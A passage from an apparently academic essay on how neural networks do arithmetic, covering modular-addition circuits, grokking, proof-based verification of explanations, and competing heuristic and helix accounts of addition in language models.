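Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on fit the first clue, and 10, 23, 36 and so on fit the second. Only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 is 7 × 13, but 113 is prime, so it can't be split up this way.

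McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use looser groups, which they call *approximate cosets*, made up of numbers that are close together on one of the circles. With k = 14, the numbers closest to 13 are 5 and 21, and with k = 35, they are 55 and 84. No other number is close to 13 on every circle, so the network can identify 13 by combining the groups.

They tested this on transformers of both types and on networks made only of MLP layers, with up to four layers. Replacing the neurons with the simple waves the theory predicts usually left accuracy unchanged. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements matched this. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

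Whether this makes the clock and the pizza "the same" depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. This is the generality problem again, and the right level of detail depends on the claim being made. The abstract description is enough to support the claim that a network adds modulo 113, but it leaves out the pizza's trouble with opposite numbers. It is also incomplete as a theory, because McCracken and colleagues don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why some networks use a handful of frequencies while others use all of them.

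In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why training leads to waves. Adding 1 to either number moves the answer one place round the circle, and the statistics of the training data have the same symmetry. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under these shifts, so training can strengthen each frequency almost independently of the others.

### The same identities in an image generator

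The networks so far choose from a fixed list of answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for the algorithm in a *diffusion model*, a network that produces an image by gradually removing noise. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum modulo 23. Given H (7) and T (19), it should draw D, because 7 + 19 − 23 = 3.

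Kim and colleagues trained the model on 90% of the pairs. Whenever they withheld a pair, they also withheld its reverse, so the model couldn't get an unseen sum by reversing a training pair. When each letter always had the same picture, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. Its attention layer contained waves with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The next layer contained products of these waves, with the signs and pairings that the identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) require.

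They then gave the model 256 different pictures of each letter. It now did the arithmetic early in denoising and spent the remaining steps on the letter's appearance. The algorithm therefore doesn't require a separate output for every answer, although the diffusion model's attention layer still gave the model a convenient way to multiply.

### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove something about its accuracy without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test with small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation into a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

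Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. The program uses the explanation to build an idealized version of the network. For each pair, it calculates how far the right answer's logit leads the others in the idealized version, and how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must be right. If the explanation is bad, the idealized version differs a lot from the real network, so the program proves very little but can't give a false guarantee.

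For 45% of the networks, this method proved an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took a third of the time needed to try every pair. Two earlier explanations of such networks had experimental support but yielded no useful guarantee, so they evidently left out much of what the networks do.

Yip and colleagues proved limits on the error in the MLP layer's approximation of the integral, which is one part of the calculation, but not on the network's accuracy. Their upper limits on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70% across the main frequencies, while the true error was only 3% to 5%. Their account therefore describes what the neurons do but doesn't explain why they do it so accurately. Gross and colleagues identify a general obstacle to better guarantees: networks contain many small errors with no pattern, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up.

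A computer can try every pair in moments, so measuring these networks' accuracy doesn't require a proof. The guarantees are useful for testing the explanations. They would matter more for a task such as adding ten-digit numbers, where a computer couldn't try every case.

### The case for a paradigm of competence

The modular addition network is a good candidate for a clear case of competence, against which to compare doubtful ones. The range is exact, and the success rate over all of it is known. Researchers can also point to the basis that Sosa requires, which lies in the weights, and they have evidence that the answers come from it. When 55 + 71 is not among the training pairs and the network outputs 13 from this basis, the answer is apt.

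Beckmann and Queloz go further and argue that the circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding" in contemporary epistemology. It brings thousands of separate sums under one principle, which is more compact than a list of memorized cases. The principle rests on geometric facts and extends to sums outside the training data. Beckmann and Queloz add that the circuit meets some of the conditions for justification, because it has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favours simplicity.

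The experiments directly support the points about unification and new sums, but the point about explanation is weaker. The identities explain *to us* why 13 is the right answer, but the network only calculates with them. It accepts only two numbers as input, so nobody can ask it why the answer is 13 or what would change if the modulus were 12. People who think understanding includes being able to answer such questions will say the network only partly understands. Competence doesn't require that ability, since an archer can be excellent without knowing any physics.

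### A finite table and a single modulus

Although a complete table would be just as accurate, and the network's more than 200,000 weights left plenty of room for one, the network worked out about 8,900 answers that it had never been given, which a table can't do. Changing one entry in a table would also change only one answer, whereas if the network uses the proposed algorithm, moving 55 to the position of 56 on every circle should raise the answer to 55 + b by one for every number b except 55.

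The network does store the positions of the 113 numbers on each circle. It had to learn these from examples, so it can handle new pairs of numbers it saw in training, but not a number that never appeared there, because that number would have no proper position.

The network also can't change the modulus. Nanda and colleagues had to train separate networks for the moduli 53, 109 and 401, because the spacing of the numbers on the circles is built into the weights. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch from 12 hours to 24 after a brief explanation. Like the failures in base 9, the network's inability to switch counts against the claim that it understands modular arithmetic in general, but not against the claim that it can add modulo 113.

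### An answer by vote

Another worry is that the last step of the algorithm may make the network look more like a collection of heuristics than a single competence. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the network's output as a majority vote in which each neuron's contribution is biased and the errors cancel out. On that description, the answer 13 would be only the winner of a vote among five frequencies.

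For the clock, this worry is mostly mistaken. Unlike a heuristic, each of the clock's frequencies gives the right answer its highest score for every pair of inputs, because with a prime modulus such as 113, no wrong answer lands on the same point of the circle. With a single frequency, however, the runner-up scores only about 0.0015 lower. Adding the other four frequencies increases the lead to 2.41, which protects the answer from noise. The frequencies are more like repeated measurements of the same quantity than like rules for different cases.

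The objection is stronger for the pizza algorithm, because each of its circles works badly for some pairs. The network that got 32.8% of sums right with one circle was using something close to a heuristic. But different circles work badly for different pairs, and the network combines them in the same way for every pair, so the combination works across the whole range. We can credit the whole network with the competence without crediting any one circle, just as we credit a person with good judgment of distance although each eye alone would often misjudge it.

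Although modular addition is a clear case, it should not set the minimum standard of evidence for general competence. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a tiny network on a task whose mathematics was already well understood. We credit people with being able to add even though nobody has traced how a person adds two numbers in comparable detail.

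## What a late jump in accuracy during training shows

The modular addition network memorized its training pairs long before it could add unseen ones. Researchers call such a late rise in held-out accuracy *grokking*. The rise may not mark the moment when a general competence replaces stored answers, so a tester may not be able to recognize competence from a graph of accuracy during training without taking the network apart.

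Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They gave small transformers part of a table of results for an operation such as addition or division, and tested them on the missing entries. In their most dramatic run, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Its accuracy on the missing entries barely improved until about step 100,000, and became nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000.

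The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together.

Long training doesn't always produce a jump. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run of 1.5 million steps on addition and subtraction. The network correctly answered about 98% of problems of familiar kinds but never solved the held-out combination of 5 and 7.

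### Three phases in the modular addition network

Nanda and colleagues could look behind the accuracy curve because they knew how the finished network adds, using waves of five key frequencies. They went back to earlier versions of the network and measured two things:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It is low if the general algorithm is enough to produce the right answers.
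- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the five key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. It is low if the network can get those pairs right without the general algorithm, as it can when it has stored the answers.

The table shows how these changed during training. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
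|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The middle phase is important because the network was changing even though the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved for 8,000 epochs. Excluded loss rose, which means that the network increasingly relied on the waves even for pairs it had memorized. Restricted loss fell, which means that the waves were becoming able to produce the correct answers on their own.

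Test accuracy stayed low because the stored answers still interfered. Suppose the pair 55 and 71 is not in the training data. The waves might make the logit for 13 higher than every other logit by 2, while the weights that store other pairs add 5 to the logit for 40. The network then outputs 40. Once training has removed the stored answers, it outputs 13, even if the waves are no stronger than before.

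Nobody can calculate these measures without knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analysing the finished network. The team also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### When did the network become competent?

Much of the general mechanism was in place before accuracy jumped, so the jump doesn't show when the network acquired the competence. Whether the network could already add at epoch 9,000 depends on what we mean by a competence. By Millière and Rathkopf's test for excusable failures, we could say the network was able to add but stored answers interfered.

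Sosa's definition supports a later date. A competence has to make success likely in normal conditions, and the stored answers were part of the network's own weights rather than an outside obstacle, like a badly worded prompt, that a tester could have removed. The later date is also more useful to someone relying on the network's answers at epoch 9,000, because most of its answers to unseen pairs would be wrong.

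Correct answers from this period are also hard to interpret. If the pair 55 and 71 *is* in the training data, the network may output 13 because of a stored entry, the waves, or both. Excluded loss doesn't show which, because it is an average over all the training pairs.

### Why training favours the general solution

It is not obvious why training should change a network that already gets every training pair right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training reduces when it includes weight decay:

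total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by increasing the lead of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, which the second term penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the stored answers, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the stored answers.

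Grokking also requires the general circuit to develop more slowly than the memorizing one, since otherwise there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two ready-made circuits whose strengths could change. Grokking occurred when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When the general circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both circuits developed equally fast, test loss fell immediately.

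Each new training pair requires another stored answer, while a general circuit already answers it correctly. Storing answers should therefore be more efficient than using a general circuit for very small training sets, but less efficient for large ones. The two are equally efficient at the *critical dataset size*, which Varma and colleagues put somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113.

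Researchers tested the idea by training networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. The more answers there were, the larger the weights had to be to produce the same logits. Networks that used the general algorithm did not need larger weights when the training set was larger.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a competence it has gained. Varma and colleagues took networks that could add every pair and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, although the new training didn't contradict the old, an effect they call *ungrokking*. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay didn't affect the final accuracy, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

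Near the critical size, a late jump in accuracy can leave a network with stored answers and a general circuit still competing to determine its output. Of 200 training runs, at least six ended with a late rise to only partial accuracy, 83% in one example.

A network that is trained further after testing can lose its general competence while its accuracy on the new training examples stays perfect. Because of this effect, called ungrokking, the tester has to repeat the held-out test on the final version.

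Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, as in the million-step run on division. They suspect that the training method itself can favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower. They also doubt that language models will show such clean jumps, since these models have many circuits that differ in efficiency and speed of learning.

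The delay depends on the details of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the delay also depends on model size. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no model size in the experiment produced a delay in all ten runs. So a network that learned without a delay may be just as competent as one that grokked.

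### Composition and comparison

A late jump can also lead to a rule that covers less than it seems to. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from them. One task was *composition*, which joins two facts. For example, the network should infer the year Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". It had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

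The training data contained all the individual facts, but conclusions drawn from only 95% of them. The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts that the network had already seen in other combinations. The out-of-distribution test used combinations of the remaining 5%, which the network had seen only individually.

After about 14,000 steps, the network classified over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test was still below 10%. Its accuracy on that test was almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on the out-of-distribution test had not improved even after 2 million steps.

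The other task was *comparison*, such as using two people's ages to decide who is younger. Here too the network generalized only after long training, but it then succeeded on both tests.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference to where the networks stored their facts. For composition, the lower layers use the first fact to get from Barack to Michelle. The upper layers then look up Michelle's year of birth, so they need their own copy of that fact. Training creates this copy only if the fact occurs as the second step of some training example. For the held-out 5%, the network still identifies Michelle, but its upper layers have no year of birth stored for her.

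Comparison doesn't require a second copy, because the lower layers look up both ages at once and the upper layers compare them. The same procedure can use any age the network has stored, whether or not that age appeared in a training comparison.

The network that grokked composition has a competence, because it can combine familiar facts in new pairs. But it can't combine every pair of facts it has stored, and the jump in accuracy doesn't reveal this limit. When Wang and colleagues let layers share weights, so that facts learned in one layer were available in another, out-of-distribution accuracy improved.

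They also found that the delay could disappear while the limit remained. With 18 conclusions per fact in the training data, accuracy on the in-distribution test reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting that data, but out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero. The number of conclusions per fact mattered much more than the total amount of data, which suggests that a critical dataset size is too simple an explanation for this task. The efficiency explanation still fits, because storing conclusions separately takes more storage with each extra conclusion, while the general circuit never needs more than two copies of each fact.

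What a network learns by grokking one operation may not help with another. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained new networks on one kind of modular arithmetic using parts of networks that had grokked another. Number representations learned from addition helped with subtraction, and those learned from subtraction helped with addition, but those learned from multiplication hindered both.

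### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some jumps don't reflect any change in how a network works. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced grokking in a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. They trained it to match the outputs of another model of the same kind, and counted an output as correct if its error was below a fixed threshold.

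Both training loss and test loss fell smoothly, but test loss fell later. Late in training, they are related roughly as follows:

test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)²

where λ, which must be less than 1 here, is the number of input values per example divided by the number of training examples. With 1,000 input values and 10,000 examples, test loss is about twice the training loss. With only 1,111 examples, it is about 380 times the training loss, so it crosses the threshold much later. The accuracy graph then shows a long delay followed by a rapid rise, although the model has been approaching the right weights steadily all along.

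In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression and other methods that aren't neural networks. The shape of the accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm.

A similar dispute concerns *emergent abilities*, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a steady gain in accuracy on each digit can look like a sudden new ability.

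But scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models that differ only in their random starting points. When the models were tested on longer sums, their scores fell into separate clusters. They still did when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) notes that a continuous measure can also mislead. In a multiple-choice test, a model may give more probability to the right option without getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones.

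In modular addition, test loss, which is continuous, dropped suddenly when accuracy jumped, so the jump is not just an effect of scoring. But restricted loss had already been falling for thousands of epochs, which means the mechanism behind the network's success on unseen pairs developed gradually.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

The small networks that grok see the same examples thousands of times, whereas language models usually see each text about once during *pretraining*, the stage in which they learn to predict text. It is therefore unclear whether grokking should happen in pretraining.

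In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used ten *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points in pretraining. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on related test questions rises later. The delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment at which the model generalized.

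Li and colleagues' method may make the jumps in accuracy look sharper than they were. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly and consistently, so accuracy on each group is bound to rise at that checkpoint, whatever caused the improvement. The delay between the training loss levelling off and the jump is better evidence, but it depends on how they matched training texts to test questions. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, note that Li and colleagues also trained each checkpoint further before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the results.

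Muckatira and colleagues tested grammar instead, in models with 35 to 130 million weights. A model had to give "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches". They searched the training text for the key phrases, here "this sketch" and "this sketches", and separated the examples with a match from those without. For five kinds of grammatical contrast, the main model reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on the examples with a match than on the others. Splitting the examples at random generally didn't produce such long delays. A continuous measure of the model's preference mostly improved over the same period, so the scoring threshold can't explain the whole result.

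This is weaker evidence of delayed generalization than the evidence from modular addition. The model had probably seen the same grammatical rule in other sentences, as Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge. Phrases in the training text may also contain more common words, which a model learns earlier, and random divisions don't control for that. The five contrasts came from a set of 67, most of which were unsuitable for the test, and a sixth suitable one showed no delay, so we can't tell how common such delays are.

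*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that performance can decline and then rise again when a language model trains repeatedly on the same data. It compares this to grokking but leaves open whether the cause is the same.

### What the delay adds to a held-out test

A late jump in accuracy is not evidence that a network has a broader competence than one that reached the same score on the same held-out test sooner. Finding out how far its competence extends still requires testing it on new combinations, longer problems or altered rules, as the composition network shows.

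The delay provides a useful control. Before the jump, the network has fitted its training data but still fails the held-out test, so fitting the training data isn't enough to pass. A tester who sees only a final score of 99% can't rule out that the network interpolated between stored answers. In a composition task, a network that had memorized its training examples scored below 10% on new combinations of familiar facts, so its later success must have come from something more than those stored answers.

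The delay also helps researchers find the mechanism, because it gives them versions of the same network that are equally accurate on the training data but not on unseen cases. In the composition network, the middle layers already contained "Michelle" before the jump, but changing that information had little effect on the answer until the network began learning to generalize, and the effect grew as it did. These comparisons should include checkpoints from well before the jump. In the modular addition network, the general algorithm took shape between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, so comparing only epochs 9,400 and 14,000 would mainly show the removal of stored answers.

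## Arithmetic in language models: many partial rules or one algorithm

Networks that grok modular addition are trained only on that task, whereas a language model learns to add from ordinary text, as a small part of learning to predict the next token. Researchers disagree about what it learns. According to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), some studies find an algorithm that works on wave-like representations of numbers, and others find a large collection of heuristics. Studies on both sides have examined some of the same models, so differences between models can't explain the whole disagreement.

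### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

To look for the circuit, the researchers patched activations from other prompts, such as "21 + 17 =", into "226 − 68 =" and measured how much this lowered the probability of 158 and raised that of 38. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there.

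To check that this circuit was enough, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over all the arithmetic prompts. They then calculated its *faithfulness*:

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit. M is the whole model, c is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The circuit in Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 over the four operations and scored lowest on multiplication, at 0.90.

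A circuit can have a faithfulness of 96% and still get more than 4% of answers wrong. Suppose the logit of 158 is half the highest logit when every component is set to its average, and 98% of the highest when only the components outside the circuit are. Faithfulness is then (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96, but another answer still has a higher logit than 158, so the output is wrong.

Within the circuit, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, to particular digits, or to two identical numbers.

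Rules like these can together pick out one answer, even though each allows many. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the logits of certain numbers: those from 150 to 180, those from 140 to 160, even numbers, and numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets all four increases.

Nikankin and colleagues classified the top 3,200 neurons for each operation by comparing the prompts that activated a neuron most with the prompts that a given heuristic should cover. If at least 60% of the prompts matched, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the neurons implemented at least one heuristic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

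They tested this by removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. Most answers were still correct, which makes sense if several heuristics support each one. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from many of the heuristics that cover a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

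The model's wrong answers seem to come from relevant neurons contributing too little, rather than from too few heuristics covering the prompt. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the prompts with wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons raised the correct answer's logit by less in total. For example, a neuron that responds to most prompts whose first number is even may not respond when that number is 226. The difference was slight, so this explanation is tentative.

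The heuristics also developed differently from the algorithm for modular addition. In Pythia-6.9B, they were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, and the final set formed gradually. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced another mechanism.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

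Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that converts these values into activations. The period is the number of steps it takes to go once round a circle. On the circle with period 10, 36 and 56 are at the same place because they have the same last digit, and on the circle with period 2, all even numbers are at the same place. The first term, *a*, grows steadily, which stretches the circles into helices.

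In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard this as a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers patched activations for the first number into a run on a different sum. At the most effective layer, the real activations raised the right answer's logit by 8.3, and activations calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.2. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

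The circles seem to make addition more precise. A straight line also fits GPT-J's representations very closely, but for sums below 100, adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

GPT-J's mistakes also support this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. An answer that is off by 10 is in the right place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and only 36 degrees away on the circle with period 100. If we score each answer by adding up the cosines, as for modular addition, the right answer gets 4, answers that are off by 10 get 3.81, and answers that are off by 1 get 1.12.

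Kantamneni and Tegmark trace GPT-J's mistakes to the last stage, where the model converts the helix for the sum into logits. A failure to carry does not seem to explain them, because answers that were 10 too low were not especially common in sums that need a carry.

Their account has gaps. They could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. When they replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept only about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use other algorithms as well.

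### Two routes to 95

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) described how MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether the answer is even. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and reported a similar division of labour.

One route estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a result near 92. The other route finds the last digit using a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first route narrows the answer to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, the last digit identifies it as 95.

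The researchers checked this by suppressing parts of the mechanism. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the description is only approximate.

When a user asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace contained no such steps, though tracing captures only part of what a model computes. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method for adding.

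A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it got an answer, but a wrong account doesn't mean the answer was a lucky guess.

### Symbols, words, code and months

If a model had separate rules for each way of writing a calculation, its competence would be narrower than we might infer from its scores. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the form. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

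The researchers identified the most important neurons for each form separately, then selected those common to all three. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all the faithfulness, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers worked normally. Removing the shared neurons did great damage, while removing the same number of random neurons did little.

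Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They infer that the failures come from how the shared circuit is activated, not from a different circuit. But these neurons sit in the layers where the answer emerges, so their activations may already contain it. The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use an answer from another form, but not why the model failed to produce it.

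On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons implemented exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms, although the types overlapped much more than expected by chance.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a more surprising case of sharing, in which Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. Asked "What month is six months after August?", for example, the model adds 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places round. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

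This worked even for many questions that the model got wrong. When asked which month is twenty months after October, the model could correctly add 20 to 10 (for October) but then fail to convert the sum, 30, into a month. A tester who saw only the wrong month might conclude that the model couldn't add 20 and 10.

The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a position on a circle with that group's period.

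### Do the accounts conflict?

The two sides partly describe the same thing in different words. If a neuron responds whenever the result is a multiple of 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the circle with period 5. Likewise, Anthropic's route for the last digit has the same function as the circle with period 10, and its route for the rough size has the same function as the straight line and the largest circle.

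But the accounts do conflict over how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated to each other. If they are, removing a neuron should harm only the sums it covers. If the neurons jointly find positions on circles, we should be able to predict the errors from the geometry. For example, removing the circle with period 2 should make the model confuse each answer with its neighbours, which are the closest to it on the larger circles. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability on questions about months did shift from the right answer to neighbouring answers.

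Each of those two neurons still implements only a partial rule. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other responds only when two even numbers give an even sum. So a single neuron can look like a heuristic while its group carries out one step of a general procedure.

The circles alone don't fully explain some neurons. If the neuron for results between 150 and 180 depended only on the circle with period 100, it would respond just as strongly to results between 50 and 80, so it must also depend on the overall size of the result. Anthropic's researchers likewise found features for answers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few circles don't capture these features well.

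A more decisive experiment would apply both accounts to one model and one set of prompts. Researchers would select the important neurons by Nikankin and colleagues' method and fit the helix formula to their activations on some pairs of numbers. On other pairs, they would replace each neuron's activation with the value the formula predicts. If accuracy hardly fell, the supposed heuristics would be parts of one algorithm. A large drop would mean that some of the neurons affect the answer in ways the formula doesn't capture.

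Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement test on GPT-J comes close to this, and its result of about 75% suggests an algorithm that leaves a good deal unexplained. Running the test on a Llama model, where the helix for the sum has less effect, would be more useful. The two teams' prompts also need to match. GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, but 80.5% when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told it to output only a number. The two teams may therefore have seen partly different behaviour in the same model.

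For now, the most plausible view is that many partial rules in these models together carry out a rough general procedure for addition, and that the models also have some rules that aren't part of it.

### Short numbers and immediate answers

All of these findings concern small sums that a model answers immediately. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, used only numbers that fit into a single token, which in the Llama models are those below 1,000. A longer number takes several tokens, which the model has to combine. Some models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, split every number into single digits, which might encourage something closer to the method taught in schools. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, how numbers split into tokens determines whether wave-like representations appear. When each number is one token, several strategies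 work, and the representation a model learns can depend on the training method.

Adding with written steps is a separate competence from adding without them. A model that writes out a twenty-digit sum column by column only has to do small sums internally, so it could be very good at long addition even if its internal method for 36 + 59 would never extend to twenty digits.

### Can a set of heuristics be a competence?

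A collection of heuristics could amount to a competence at adding, because heuristics for different parts of the range may together cover all of it, as the circles of a pizza network do. Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right when both numbers are between 0 and 300. It is clearly not using a table of stored answers, since there are 90,601 such pairs and only 3,200 top neurons, most of which respond to patterns that many pairs share. A rule about numbers ending in 6 applies to 226 whether or not the training text contained that sum. Nobody has checked which of the pairs were in the training text, so the evidence about unseen pairs is indirect.

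Human skills often work like this too. Many people who add 36 and 59 in their heads probably notice that the answer is a little under 100 and ends in 5, and we still say they can add.

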